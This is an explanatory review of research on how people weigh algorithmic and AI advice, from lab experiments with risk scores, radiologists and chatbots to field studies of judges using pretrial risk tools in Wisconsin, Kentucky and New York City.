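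Logg, Minson and Moore reported what looks like the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Participants estimated something, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph or a song's place in the charts, then saw a number and could revise their estimate. Some were told the number came from an algorithm, others that it came from people. In the photograph task, the weight of advice was about 0.45 when the number supposedly came from an algorithm and about 0.30 when it supposedly came from people.

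The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and participants in the 2015 experiments who had not seen the model make one were also fairly willing to use it. The preference for the algorithm shrank when Logg and colleagues made people choose between its estimate and their own, instead of another person's. The 2015 participants also had to accept or reject the model for a whole set of predictions, whereas someone who can revise an estimate may move only part of the way toward the algorithm's.

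Neither comparison shows whether people relied on the algorithm as much as they should have. A weight of 0.45, though higher than 0.30, is still under-reliance if the advice is much better than the person's own guess. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes an experiment in which people had several kinds of adviser, including a "double" whose characteristics resembled their own. Advice improved their performance, but by less than it could have, because they gave their own judgement too much weight. The researchers also think people accept that an adviser knows more on average but struggle to apply this to a single case, deciding a little too often that it is an exception. Most cases that feel like exceptions are not, although Meehl's professor with the broken leg was a real one.

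### Anchoring on a defendant's score

Vaccaro and Waldo (2019) tested how a risk score affects people's predictions about defendants. They used profiles of 40 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants from 1 to 10. In their first experiment, 225 paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated each defendant's risk and predicted whether they would commit another crime within two years. Participants who saw only the profiles were right 54.2% of the time. Those who also saw the COMPAS score were right 51.0% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. COMPAS was right 65% of the time, so copying it would have been about 11 points more accurate than judging from the profiles alone. A third group also read a warning about possible racial bias in the tool, modelled on one recommended by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, and did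 no better or worse.

In a second experiment, Vaccaro and Waldo showed one group scores 3 points below the real ones and another group scores 3 points above, within the limits of the scale. The first group gave the defendants an average rating of 3.88, and the second gave the same defendants 5.96. On average, participants' ratings differed by about 57% as much as the displayed scores did. The score therefore had a large influence on ratings, although displaying the correct one had not made people more accurate.

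Vaccaro and Waldo call this anchoring, a bias in which people start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little. In the classic demonstration from 1974, people spun a rigged roulette wheel and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African. Those who spun a 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who spun a 65 guessed 45%.

The COMPAS score's influence on participants was not necessarily excessive. The score carries information about the defendant, and COMPAS was more accurate than the participants, so someone who knew that should have moved towards the score. In the roulette wheel experiment, any influence was a mistake because the wheel carries no information about the United Nations. The COMPAS experiment does show, however, that people working from a short profile won't notice an error of 3 points on a 10-point scale.

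### Accuracy with and without the score

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, trained a machine-learning model on the records of American felony defendants to predict whether someone released before trial would be arrested or miss a court date. The model was well calibrated, and its AUC of 0.67 was similar to that of tools courts use. The 554 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, each read profiles of 25 defendants and estimated the probability of either outcome in steps of 10%. About half also saw the model's estimate.

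Green and Chen scored each answer as 1 minus the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. If a defendant stays out of trouble, an estimate of 0% scores 1, an estimate of 50% scores 0.75 and an estimate of 100% scores 0. Seeing the model's estimates raised participants' average score from 0.756 to 0.786, but the model alone averaged 0.807, and 64% of the people who saw its estimates scored lower than it did.

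On average, participants moved 61% of the way from the unaided group's estimate to the model's. Green and Chen take this to mean that people gave the model more weight than their own judgement. But participants should have moved nearly all the way, because the model's estimate was calibrated and they had almost no information the model lacked. The profiles added only the defendant's race and gender to the five facts the model used. The ten people who said they followed the model completely had the highest average score of any group, and the nine who said they ignored it had the lowest.

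When participants departed from the estimate, they often counted evidence twice. They tended to go above it for defendants who were younger, had been arrested for violence or had longer records, although the model had already taken these facts into account. The judge who raises a score because of a pending charge makes the same mistake. This double counting had a racial effect because Black defendants in the data had more previous arrests and convictions on average. Participants went above the model's estimate in 30% of predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. After Green and Chen controlled for the other facts in the profile, race was not significantly related to these departures.

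The defendant's race seemed to affect how far participants followed the model when its estimate was higher than the unaided group's. Their estimates moved 68% of the way from the unaided group's estimate to the model's for Black defendants, and 54% for white defendants. When the model's estimate was lower, the two percentages were almost equal.

Later that year, Green and Chen repeated the test with 1,156 people predicting defendants' behaviour and 732 predicting whether borrowers would default (*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*). The table's last column is a benchmark calculated from the outcomes in their samples, where 32% of defendants and 26% of borrowers had the bad outcome.

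| Average score | People alone | People shown the estimate | Model alone | 30% for every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.803 | 0.781 |
| Borrowers | 0.757 | 0.802 | 0.823 | 0.806 |

*First three columns from Green and Chen; last column calculated.*

An estimate of 30% for every case would have scored slightly higher than the participants did, even though they read each profile and saw the model's estimate. Much of their loss came from estimates that were too far from the base rate, and seeing the model's estimate only partly corrected this.

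### Judging how good the score is

In both studies, Green and Chen asked participants how confident they were and how accurate they thought the model was. More confident participants did no better, and in some groups did worse. Participants' ratings of the model's accuracy did not rise with its actual accuracy on the cases they had seen. In the second study, Green and Chen also checked whether people relied on the model more when its estimate was closer to the outcome. They tested this for five ways of presenting the estimate, each with defendants and with borrowers. Reliance rose with accuracy in one of the ten comparisons, fell in three and showed no clear relationship in six.

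Green and Chen conclude that people cannot be expected to catch a model's mistakes, although courts often assume they will. The conclusion is reasonable, but these tests were very hard to pass. If the model gives two similar defendants a 30% chance of arrest and only one is arrested, its estimate for that one scores worse, though nobody could have told from the profiles which one it would be. Participants also had the same facts as the model, and most never learnt the outcomes. A judge with information that the model wasn't given has at least a chance of telling when to depart from its estimate.

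One group learned the outcome after every prediction, which made their predictions worse. On the first defendant, 43% gave the same probability as the model. After that, only about 26% did, and many began to answer 0% or 100%. Their average score fell to 0.751, about the same as for people who had no model. This resembles algorithm aversion, but it has an extra cause when the output is a probability. A defendant is either arrested or not, so a sound estimate of 30% looks wrong either way.

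In the first study, participants who said the model had influenced them more had in fact moved further towards its estimates.

### When a score changes the decision threshold

A risk score may affect a decision even if the person's estimate of the risk stays the same. Green and Chen tested this in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), with 2,140 lay participants. Some decided whether to release defendants, and others whether to approve government loans for home improvements. Both decisions involve more than risk, since detention takes away people's liberty and a refused loan may leave a family in poor housing.

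Seeing a risk estimate changed how participants weighed these considerations. In the pretrial setting, they became more sensitive to increases in perceived risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In the loan setting, they became more cautious overall, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. These changes counteracted the benefit of more accurate predictions. In terms of the threshold rule, the estimate changed how serious people considered each kind of error, although it contained no information about how serious those errors were.

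A judge can therefore estimate a probability more accurately and still make a decision she would not have endorsed beforehand. Experiments that measure only the accuracy of predictions would count this as an improvement.

### What lay participants can stand in for

Nearly all participants in these experiments on defendants were lay people working online. They had no experience of the tool, no one to answer to and only a paragraph about each defendant. Judges hear from lawyers, see the defendant and may know how earlier cases turned out. This gives them more information that the tool lacks, but also more vivid details that they could overreact to.

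Vaccaro and Waldo argue that anchoring would affect judges in much the same way. They cite a 1987 experiment in which a house's asking price influenced estate agents' valuations almost as much as students'. In a 2006 experiment they also cite, judges rolled loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Those who rolled high numbers gave an average of eight months in prison, compared with five for those who rolled low numbers. These results make it plausible that a displayed score would influence a judge, but the experiments don't measure how large that effect would be or whether it would improve the judge's decisions.

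Higher stakes might also change how people use a score. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) simulated higher stakes by paying participants for correct predictions about defendants, or for avoiding one kind of error. These payments didn't make participants more responsive to the machine's advice, but paying them to follow it did. A few dollars are a poor substitute for a judge's worries about re-election or a defendant's life, so the result is weak evidence of how real pressure affects a court.

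### Doctors given wrong suggestions

Researchers have planted errors to see whether professionals catch them. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps decide what happens to the patient next. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system. According to Inside Precision Medicine, these suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

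| Share of mammograms the radiologist got right | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | almost 80% | under 20% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82% | 45.5% |

*Figures from Inside Precision Medicine. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in practice.*

Experience seems to have protected radiologists from wrong suggestions, but far from completely. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 27 participants, split by experience. The gap between the columns also combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. If an inexperienced radiologist would have got 60% right alone, correct suggestions raised her accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. She also had some reason to trust the eleventh suggestion after ten correct ones in a row.

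In two experiments, Vinas and colleagues (2026) gave physicians enough evidence to discover that an AI was wrong. They recruited 223 people online who said they were doctors. Each participant saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. A fictional AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The participant decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learnt whether the patient recovered. The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect.

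| | "Highly sensitive" | "Less sensitive" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness (0–100) | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness (0–100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

*Figures from Vinas and colleagues.*

The physicians made the labels harder to disprove by following them. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 patients in the "highly sensitive" group, which left only about three untreated for comparison. They treated far fewer patients in the other group. About 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients recovered, compared with about 48% of the others, and this difference came entirely from whom the physicians chose to treat. Anyone who compared those totals would have thought the AI was right. Comparing only treated patients would have revealed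 the error, because they recovered equally often in both groups.

This can't explain the second experiment, in which all groups recovered at the same rate. There the physicians saw roughly 16 treated patients recover in one group and 8 in the other. They may have focused on these recoveries and paid too little attention to the patients who recovered untreated.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the labels might have been sensible at first, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. But this doesn't justify their final ratings, which they gave after seeing all 60 patients. In the first experiment, neither ratings of the AI's reliability nor general attitudes to AI predicted how often physicians treated each group.

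### Chatbots that are usually wrong

Some of the highest rates of acceptance come from experiments with chatbots, which answer in words instead of giving a probability. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the language model in the study, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

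In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In a repeat with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI were right on 27.5% of questions and people with it on 9.2%. Some people with AI must therefore have answered wrongly when they would otherwise have been right, not only when they would have declined. In the one experiment where researchers measured confidence, it averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

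Marcoccia and colleagues then paid people 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. People with access to the chatbot consulted it less and were right more often (in the fourth experiment, for example, 16% of the time instead of 11%). They still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. The results were similar in the last experiment, where the chatbot's answer appeared without anyone asking for it.

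When a calibrated model has little information about a case, it gives a probability close to the base rate, which indicates its uncertainty, whereas Step 3.5 Flash simply named a colour or an animal. The experiments show that a confident answer can make people less willing to stay undecided, and a doctor may respond similarly to a bare flag of "tumour". The experiments don't show that people would accept an estimate of 35% as readily.

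Shaw and Nave (2026) obtained similar results with reasoning questions. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that more than half of their participants chose to use ChatGPT. *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking* quotes Ars Technica as reporting that the 1,372 participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time.

### Forecasters who see a model's numbers

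Forecasting experiments avoid some of these problems, because researchers don't have to plant errors and the outcomes eventually become known. In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, people who worked in American national security gave an algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and their estimates were less accurate as a result.

*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports on a competition funded by the American government, in which 1,085 people forecast 398 real events over eight months. Some could see forecasts from statistical models, while others could see only the historical data. Among skilled forecasters, those who saw the models' forecasts were more accurate. These forecasters had time to look for news that the models lacked, unlike the online participants who were given a paragraph about a defendant.

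In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to forecast quantities such as the closing value of a stock index. One group could consult a language model assistant instructed to reason like an expert forecaster. Another could consult an assistant instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A comparison group used an older model that gave no forecasts. Both assistants improved accuracy by between 24% and 28%. Without one unusual question, the improvement was 41% with the expert-style assistant and 29% with the overconfident one.

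Surprisingly, the assistant helped people even with such bad instructions. Its forecasts may still have been better than the participants' own, or people may have benefited from the other information it gave them. The comparison group had a weaker model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing a forecast from the effect of talking to a more capable chatbot. The forecasts were also of quantities rather than probabilities, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how people combine a model's probability with their own.

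### The average across experiments

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest synthesis of such experiments. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, and compares people using an AI with people alone, with AI alone, and with whichever of those two was better.

In one meta-analysis, people using an AI did better than people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large difference. But they did worse, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as text, showed signs of gains. Vinas and colleagues cite the meta-analysis as an example of people and AI achieving more together than either alone, but its average result was the opposite.

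In Green and Chen's experiments, the estimate made people more accurate, but the model alone was more accurate still, which matches the average pattern. The meta-analysis found that people and AI together did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed the person, and better than the person alone when the person outperformed the AI. People who outperform a model may be better at recognising when to listen to it. They also lose less by keeping to their own opinion, which the experiments on algorithm aversion suggest many people do anyway.

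An average over 106 experiments is a weak guide to how people will do in a particular court or clinic. Many of the experiments, like Green and Chen's, gave people only the facts the model had, so they had little to add. To learn whether its doctors improve on a model, a hospital needs an experiment in which they have the patient's history, the examination and the time they would have at work.

### How often people are misled in practice

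Experiments with planted errors can show that people will accept a wrong output, but not how often this happens at work, because the researchers decide how often the AI is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues made it wrong on 12 of 50 mammograms. Marcoccia and colleagues made it wrong almost every time, and they say nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

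Suppose a doctor would correctly diagnose 80 of 100 patients on her own, and she uses a model that is right for 95 and whose errors are unrelated to hers. Of the 5 patients the model gets wrong, she would have diagnosed 4 correctly, but she follows the model on 3 of those 4. A planted-error study would report that she abandons her correct answer 75% of the time when the model is wrong. But she would have been wrong about 19 of the 95 patients the model gets right, and she accepts its correction for 10 of them. Overall, she gets 87 diagnoses right with the model, 10 gained and 3 lost.

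If the model were right for only 70 patients and her habits stayed the same, she would do worse with it than without it. Following it would make her wrong about 18 patients she would otherwise have diagnosed correctly and right about 7 she would have misdiagnosed, so she would get 69 diagnoses right instead of 80. Her 75% is the same in both cases, so the hospital can't use it to decide whether to give her the model.

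A doctor might also behave differently in practice than in an experiment. If the real model is wrong less often than the experimental one, she may check it less carefully and accept a larger share of its errors. If she has learnt where it tends to fail, she may accept a smaller share. Real errors also differ from planted ones. For example, a model and a radiologist may both miss a tumour because the image is blurred, so the model's estimate neither causes her mistake nor helps her avoid it. To estimate how often these things happen, researchers need records of real cases that include the model's estimate, the person's decision and the outcome.

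## Field evidence on judges who are shown risk scores

In several American courts, judges see a risk tool's output before deciding whether to release a defendant. These judges know more about each defendant than the online participants in most experiments did, and they are accountable for their decisions. In Wisconsin, researchers randomised which cases came with a score. In Kentucky, a change in the law let an economist separate the effect of a score from the effect of a recommendation. Elsewhere, researchers have counted how often judges follow a tool's recommendation.

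### What reaches the judge

A pretrial tool usually turns a short list of facts from court records into points. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, lists the twelve questions in Kentucky's tool. The version in force from March 2011 gave 7 points for a pending case, 2 each for an earlier missed court date, misdemeanour convictions and a history of drug or alcohol abuse, and 1 for having no verified means of support. A defendant with a pending case, a missed court date, misdemeanour convictions and a drug history has 13 of a possible 24 points, or 14 if he also can't show how he supports himself.

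Court staff labeled scores from 6 to 13 points "moderate risk" and a score of 14 "high risk", and told the judge only the label.

Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, get more detail from a printout of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the tool also used in New Mexico. The printout gives the PSA scores, a recommendation and the criminal history behind them. New York City's tool gives one of three recommendations: release on recognizance (on a promise to return, without bail), consider all options, or not recommended for release on recognizance. A judge who sees no probability may focus mainly on the recommendation.

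### The Dane County trial

At a first hearing in Dane County, the judge chooses mainly between a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to be released. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe a trial that ran there from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. To their knowledge, it was the first to randomise whether a real judge saw risk scores. Clerks numbered cases in order of arrival and calculated the PSA for all of them, but gave the judge the printout only for even-numbered cases. Prosecutors did not know which number was coming next, so they could not steer cases into one group.

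In both groups the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Defence lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's job, family and time in the area, and prosecutors sometimes said more about the arrest or the defendant's record. The judge therefore had private information in many cases.

The main results come from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), which analyses 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The paper presents these findings as an illustration of its method until the full data are ready.

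The judge chose a signature bond in 705 of 943 cases without the printout and in 705 of 948 cases with it, just under 75% both times. Anyone who looked only at those totals would conclude that the judge had ignored the tool. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of the paper with the same title, also give the counts for each type of recommendation, and these show a different pattern:

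| Tool's recommendation | Judge imposed cash bail, no printout | Judge imposed cash bail, with printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |

*Calculated from the counts in the 2024 version of Ben-Michael and colleagues.*

When shown the printout, the judge was more lenient if the tool recommended leniency and stricter if it recommended cash bail. The two shifts cancelled out in the totals. Agreement between judge and tool rose from 69.9% of cases to 75.5%, an increase unlikely to be due to chance.

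The judge agreed with 69.9% of the tool's recommendations without seeing them, a figure that is rarely measured. Agreement was 75.5% when the judge saw the printout. The comparison suggests that about 70 of those 75 points would have occurred without the printout, since the tool and the judge were looking at many of the same facts. An auditor who had only the cases with printouts might take the 75.5% as a sign of heavy reliance. Even with the printout, the judge departed from the recommendation in about a quarter of cases, and 70% of those decisions were more lenient than the tool recommended.

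The effect may have differed between men and women, although the PSA does not use gender. In Imai and colleagues' published counts, 79% of women got a signature bond without the printout and 84% with it, while for men the shares were 74% and 72%. They call their evidence on this suggestive. With only about 200 women in each group, chance could explain a gap of that size.

### Mistakes that nobody can observe

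To find out whether the printout improved decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues had to count two kinds of mistake. In a miss, the judge gives a signature bond to someone who is then arrested again. In a false alarm, the judge requires cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond. Court records show the misses but not the false alarms, because nobody sees what a defendant given cash bail would have done on a signature bond (the selective labels problem).

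Random assignment lets researchers measure the change in false alarms without knowing how many there were. Case numbers decided whether the judge got a printout, so the two groups of defendants should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of these people either received a signature bond and was observed to stay out of trouble, or received cash bail and became a false alarm. So if the share of observed successes is one percentage point higher with the printout, the share of false alarms must be one point lower.

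The counts in Imai and colleagues, from a slightly earlier version of the data, can serve as an example:

| Outcome of a signature bond | No printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest (a miss) | 211 of 943 (22.4%) | 202 of 948 (21.3%) |
| No new arrest | 494 of 943 (52.4%) | 503 of 948 (53.1%) |

*Calculated from the counts in Imai and colleagues.*

Misses fell by about 1.1 points. Visible successes rose by about 0.7 points, so false alarms fell by the same amount, and total mistakes fell by slightly less than 2 points. Chance could easily produce a change of that size. A rough calculation from these counts gives a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the trial can't rule out a real benefit or harm of a few points. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for the defendants' characteristics and also found no significant change, either overall or among white, non-white, male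 or female defendants.

The calculation is also valid only if the printout affected defendants solely through the judge's decision. This would not hold if, for example, a judge told a defendant that the tool had rated him high risk and this frightened him into appearing in court.

The definition of a mistake is also simplified. Cash bail counts as the correct decision for anyone who would have been arrested again on a signature bond, even if he paid the bail and was still arrested again.

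### The judge against the tool

The tool never set bail alone, but the researchers could calculate what it would have recommended for every defendant. When the judge and the tool agree, they make the same mistakes, so only their disagreements matter for comparing them. In the group without printouts, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the tool would have recommended cash bail, and how each of them behaved is on record. The judge imposed cash bail on another 89 people for whom the tool would have recommended a signature bond, and how they would have behaved on one is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated a range from the best case for the tool to the worst.

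Even allowing for that range, following the tool alone would have led to clearly more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed, with no clear difference in misses. The researchers also had Llama 3, an older open-source language model, make recommendations from the PSA's inputs. Following those would also have led to more unnecessary bail.

Whether this makes the judge better depends on how the two kinds of mistake are weighted. For new arrests, the judge did clearly better overall only if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a miss. At lower ratios the data are inconclusive, though the tool was never clearly ahead. The trial is therefore inconclusive for someone who, like the judge in Sandoval County, thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. For missed court dates and violent offences, the 2024 version of the paper reports that the tool also made more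 mistakes than the judge when both kinds count equally.

The comparison tests the county's recommendations more than the scores behind them. The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases and the judge imposed it in 25%. Most defendants in the sample stayed out of trouble, so a rule that imposes bail more often will usually impose it on more people who didn't need it. The tool might have done better in the comparison if a more lenient matrix had been used to turn the same scores into recommendations.

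Ben-Michael and colleagues also searched for the kinds of case in which the judge should see the recommendation. They concluded that judges should see it only in cases with high scores for both missed court dates and new arrests, together with a violence flag. Providing it only in these cases would have cut the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never providing it.

### One judge who saw half the scores

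Raji and Liu (2025) report in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that only one judge took part in the trial. The 1,891 cases therefore provide substantial evidence of how this judge used the PSA but none of how much judges differ. A colleague who was worse at judging risk might have gained more from the tool, and one who trusted it more might have followed its stricter recommendations and imposed more unnecessary bail. More cases from the same courtroom would narrow the margin of error but would not show how other judges would use the tool.

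Raji and Liu also argue that the design may have changed the judge's behaviour. People like to decide similar cases consistently. A judge who gets a printout for only half her cases may keep to a routine that works without one. Or she may notice what tends to raise the score and apply that lesson to cases without a printout, which would make the two groups more alike. Either way, the trial would understate the effect of scores in a court where every file has one.

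They express the first possibility as a formula in which a judge's responsiveness grows with the share of her cases that carry a score. Responsiveness is the chance that she switches to the recommendation when she would otherwise have decided differently. Suppose a judge and a tool would disagree in 30% of cases. If she switches in 20% of those disagreements when half her files have scores, the measured effect in a trial will be a changed decision in 6% of the cases with a score. If she switches in 40% of them once every file has one, the effect after adoption will be 12%.

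A trial that shows scores in half the cases can also overstate the tool's effect, because a judge may have time and jail space to act on only so many high-risk warnings and could respond less to each one as their number grows. In a third version of the formula, the judge trusts the tool less each time she sees it make an error.

To gauge the possible effect, Raji and Liu used the Dane County data to simulate several judges who followed these formulas. For some groups of defendants, changing how the scores were spread among the judges changed the estimated effect by up to ten times. Because the judges' behaviour was assumed, the simulation shows only that the problem could be large. Imai and colleagues had found no significant evidence that a printout in one case affected the decision in the next. But Raji and Liu point out that this test reshuffles the order of the cases while the share with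 printouts stays at half, so it can't detect a response to the share itself. To detect that, researchers would have to randomise whole judges, so that some always saw scores and others never did, and they would need far more than one judge.

### A recommendation added to an existing score

The Dane County printout contained scores and a recommendation, so the trial can't separate their effects on the judge. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a place where the two were introduced at different times.

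In Kentucky, a pretrial officer phones a judge within 24 hours of an arrest and describes the case, and the judge sets bail in a few minutes. From 8 June 2011, a state law recommended that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Before then, officers could already mention whether a defendant was low, moderate or high risk. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how risk was scored or labelled. To depart from the recommendation, a judge only had to give the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

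A judge who already knows that a defendant is labeled "moderate risk" learns nothing more about the defendant's risk from a recommendation that follows automatically from that label. If recommendations influence judges only by conveying information, the law should not have changed their decisions.

Albright examined about 131,000 cases. Before the law, judges set no money bail for 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Afterwards, that share rose to about 46%, while decisions about high-risk defendants barely changed. The share released without money bail rose at every score from 0 to 13. Judges still imposed money bail or detention on roughly half of the people whom the law recommended releasing without money bail.

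The law made other changes, and much of Albright's work is ruling them out as explanations. It required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so she dropped those offences from the data. It also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so part of the 15 points might come from judges who were hearing the levels for the first time.

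To deal with this, she compared people on either side of the line between 13 and 14 points. Before the law, those with 13 were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, partly because of the milder label and partly because fewer had felony convictions. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The 6.2-percentage-point difference between the gaps is her estimate of the recommendation's effect on borderline cases, where only about 16% of people with 14 points avoided money bail.

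She then compared cases on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. If labels had the same influence whenever judges used them, judges must have been using them in about 80% of cases before the law. Correcting for the other 20% gives an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30% to 40% more lenient decisions in borderline cases.

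Albright's simpler check of people charged with misdemeanours who had a score of zero, meaning no record and no other risk factor, supports this. A judge hardly needs a tool to see that such a person is low risk, yet the share who avoided money bail rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The estimates at the cut-off are fairly noisy because Albright had less than three months of data from before the law. She thinks the recommendation worked because it protected judges from blame, since they could point to it if a defendant they released committed a crime. But judges may also have taken the law as a statement of how much risk the state would accept, and deferred to it. Either motive would change the decision threshold but not the estimated probability, and the court data don't record judges' reasons.

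### When a mistake costs more against a recommendation

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model the same idea mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. Their decision-maker has private information and reasons correctly about probabilities. She differs from the decision-maker in the standard account only in that a mistake is worse for her if she made it against the tool's recommendation. A judge who makes such a mistake may face an audit or bad publicity, or may simply regret it more.

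Without a recommendation, she follows the usual threshold rule and detains when the probability of a new arrest exceeds F / (F + M), where F is the cost of a false alarm and M that of a miss. If the tool recommends detention and a miss would then cost her an extra E, she detains when

probability > F / (F + M + E)

If the tool recommends release, and detaining a harmless person against that advice would cost her an extra G, she detains when

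probability > (F + G) / (F + G + M)

If M is four times F, her threshold for detention is 20%. If E is five times F, a recommendation to detain lowers the threshold to 10%. If G equals F, a recommendation to release raises it from 20% to 33%. These changes in her threshold are separate from any effect the tool has on her estimate of the risk.

Suppose a tool recommends detention for 100 defendants, and the judge's private information divides them into 50 with a 15% chance of a new arrest and 50 with a 45% chance. She would release the first 50 with a threshold of 20%, but would detain all 100 with a threshold of 10%. Detaining a person at 15% has an expected loss of 0.85, compared with 0.60 for releasing him, so the lower threshold does more harm on average. It also hides her private information, because the court's records would show complete agreement with the tool even if a researcher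 who asked her for probabilities would find no deference.

Albright makes a slightly different argument, supposing that a judge is blamed less for a miss after following a lenient recommendation. If the blame fell by half, the same judge's threshold for detention would rise from 20% to 33%. This seems to explain the Kentucky results better than a penalty for needless detention does, because the public rarely learns that a detained person would have stayed out of trouble.

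The evidence about blame is mostly anecdotal. Albright cites a report that New York City judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a defendant given low bail later committed a lethal crime. The district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail was out of line with the defendant's risk assessment.

If McLaughlin and Spiess are right, a tool's designers should recommend an action less often when people are reluctant to go against that recommendation, and should make no recommendation when the tool is least certain. They derive this from their model and have not tested it in a court.

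### How often judges follow the recommendation

Several studies measure how often judges follow a tool's recommendations but have no comparison group. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reported on Kentucky and Virginia, which had both introduced risk tools to keep low-risk people out of jail or prison. The tools recommended less incarceration for many defendants, but the reforms had little or no effect on incarceration rates. Judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations.

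Albright found that the same Kentucky law had a large effect on a different outcome, whether judges required money bail. Some defendants who must post bail do so and go home, so a court can stop requiring it of many people without jailing many fewer.

Judges in Virginia use the tool in sentencing, where risk is only one consideration. Young people are more likely than older people to be arrested again, but a judge may also think them less to blame. Such a judge could accept a high risk estimate for a 19-year-old and still reject the prison term that goes with it. Albright cites researchers including Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, two economists who have studied sentencing in Virginia, for the point that people may respond differently to an algorithm depending on the age or other characteristics of the person the decision concerns.

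*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a RAND study by Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), measured how much judges differed in following the tool's recommendations. When the tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. A judge's age, previous occupation and district helped predict who followed it, but half of the variation was not explained by anything the researchers observed. Judges who departed from the tool often gave more weight than it did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge.

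New York City has figures for a whole court system. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025) compares judges' decisions with a tool that estimates how likely people are to return to court, which is also what state law asks judges to consider. According to Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment*, a summary of the findings, the researchers examined 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023, and the tool recommended release on recognizance in 88% of them. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* gives the results by charge:

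| Charge | Tool recommended release | Judges granted release, all cases | Judges followed a release recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% | 30% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 42% | 51% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 78% | 83% |

*Figures from Davis Vanguard. "Release" means release on recognizance.*

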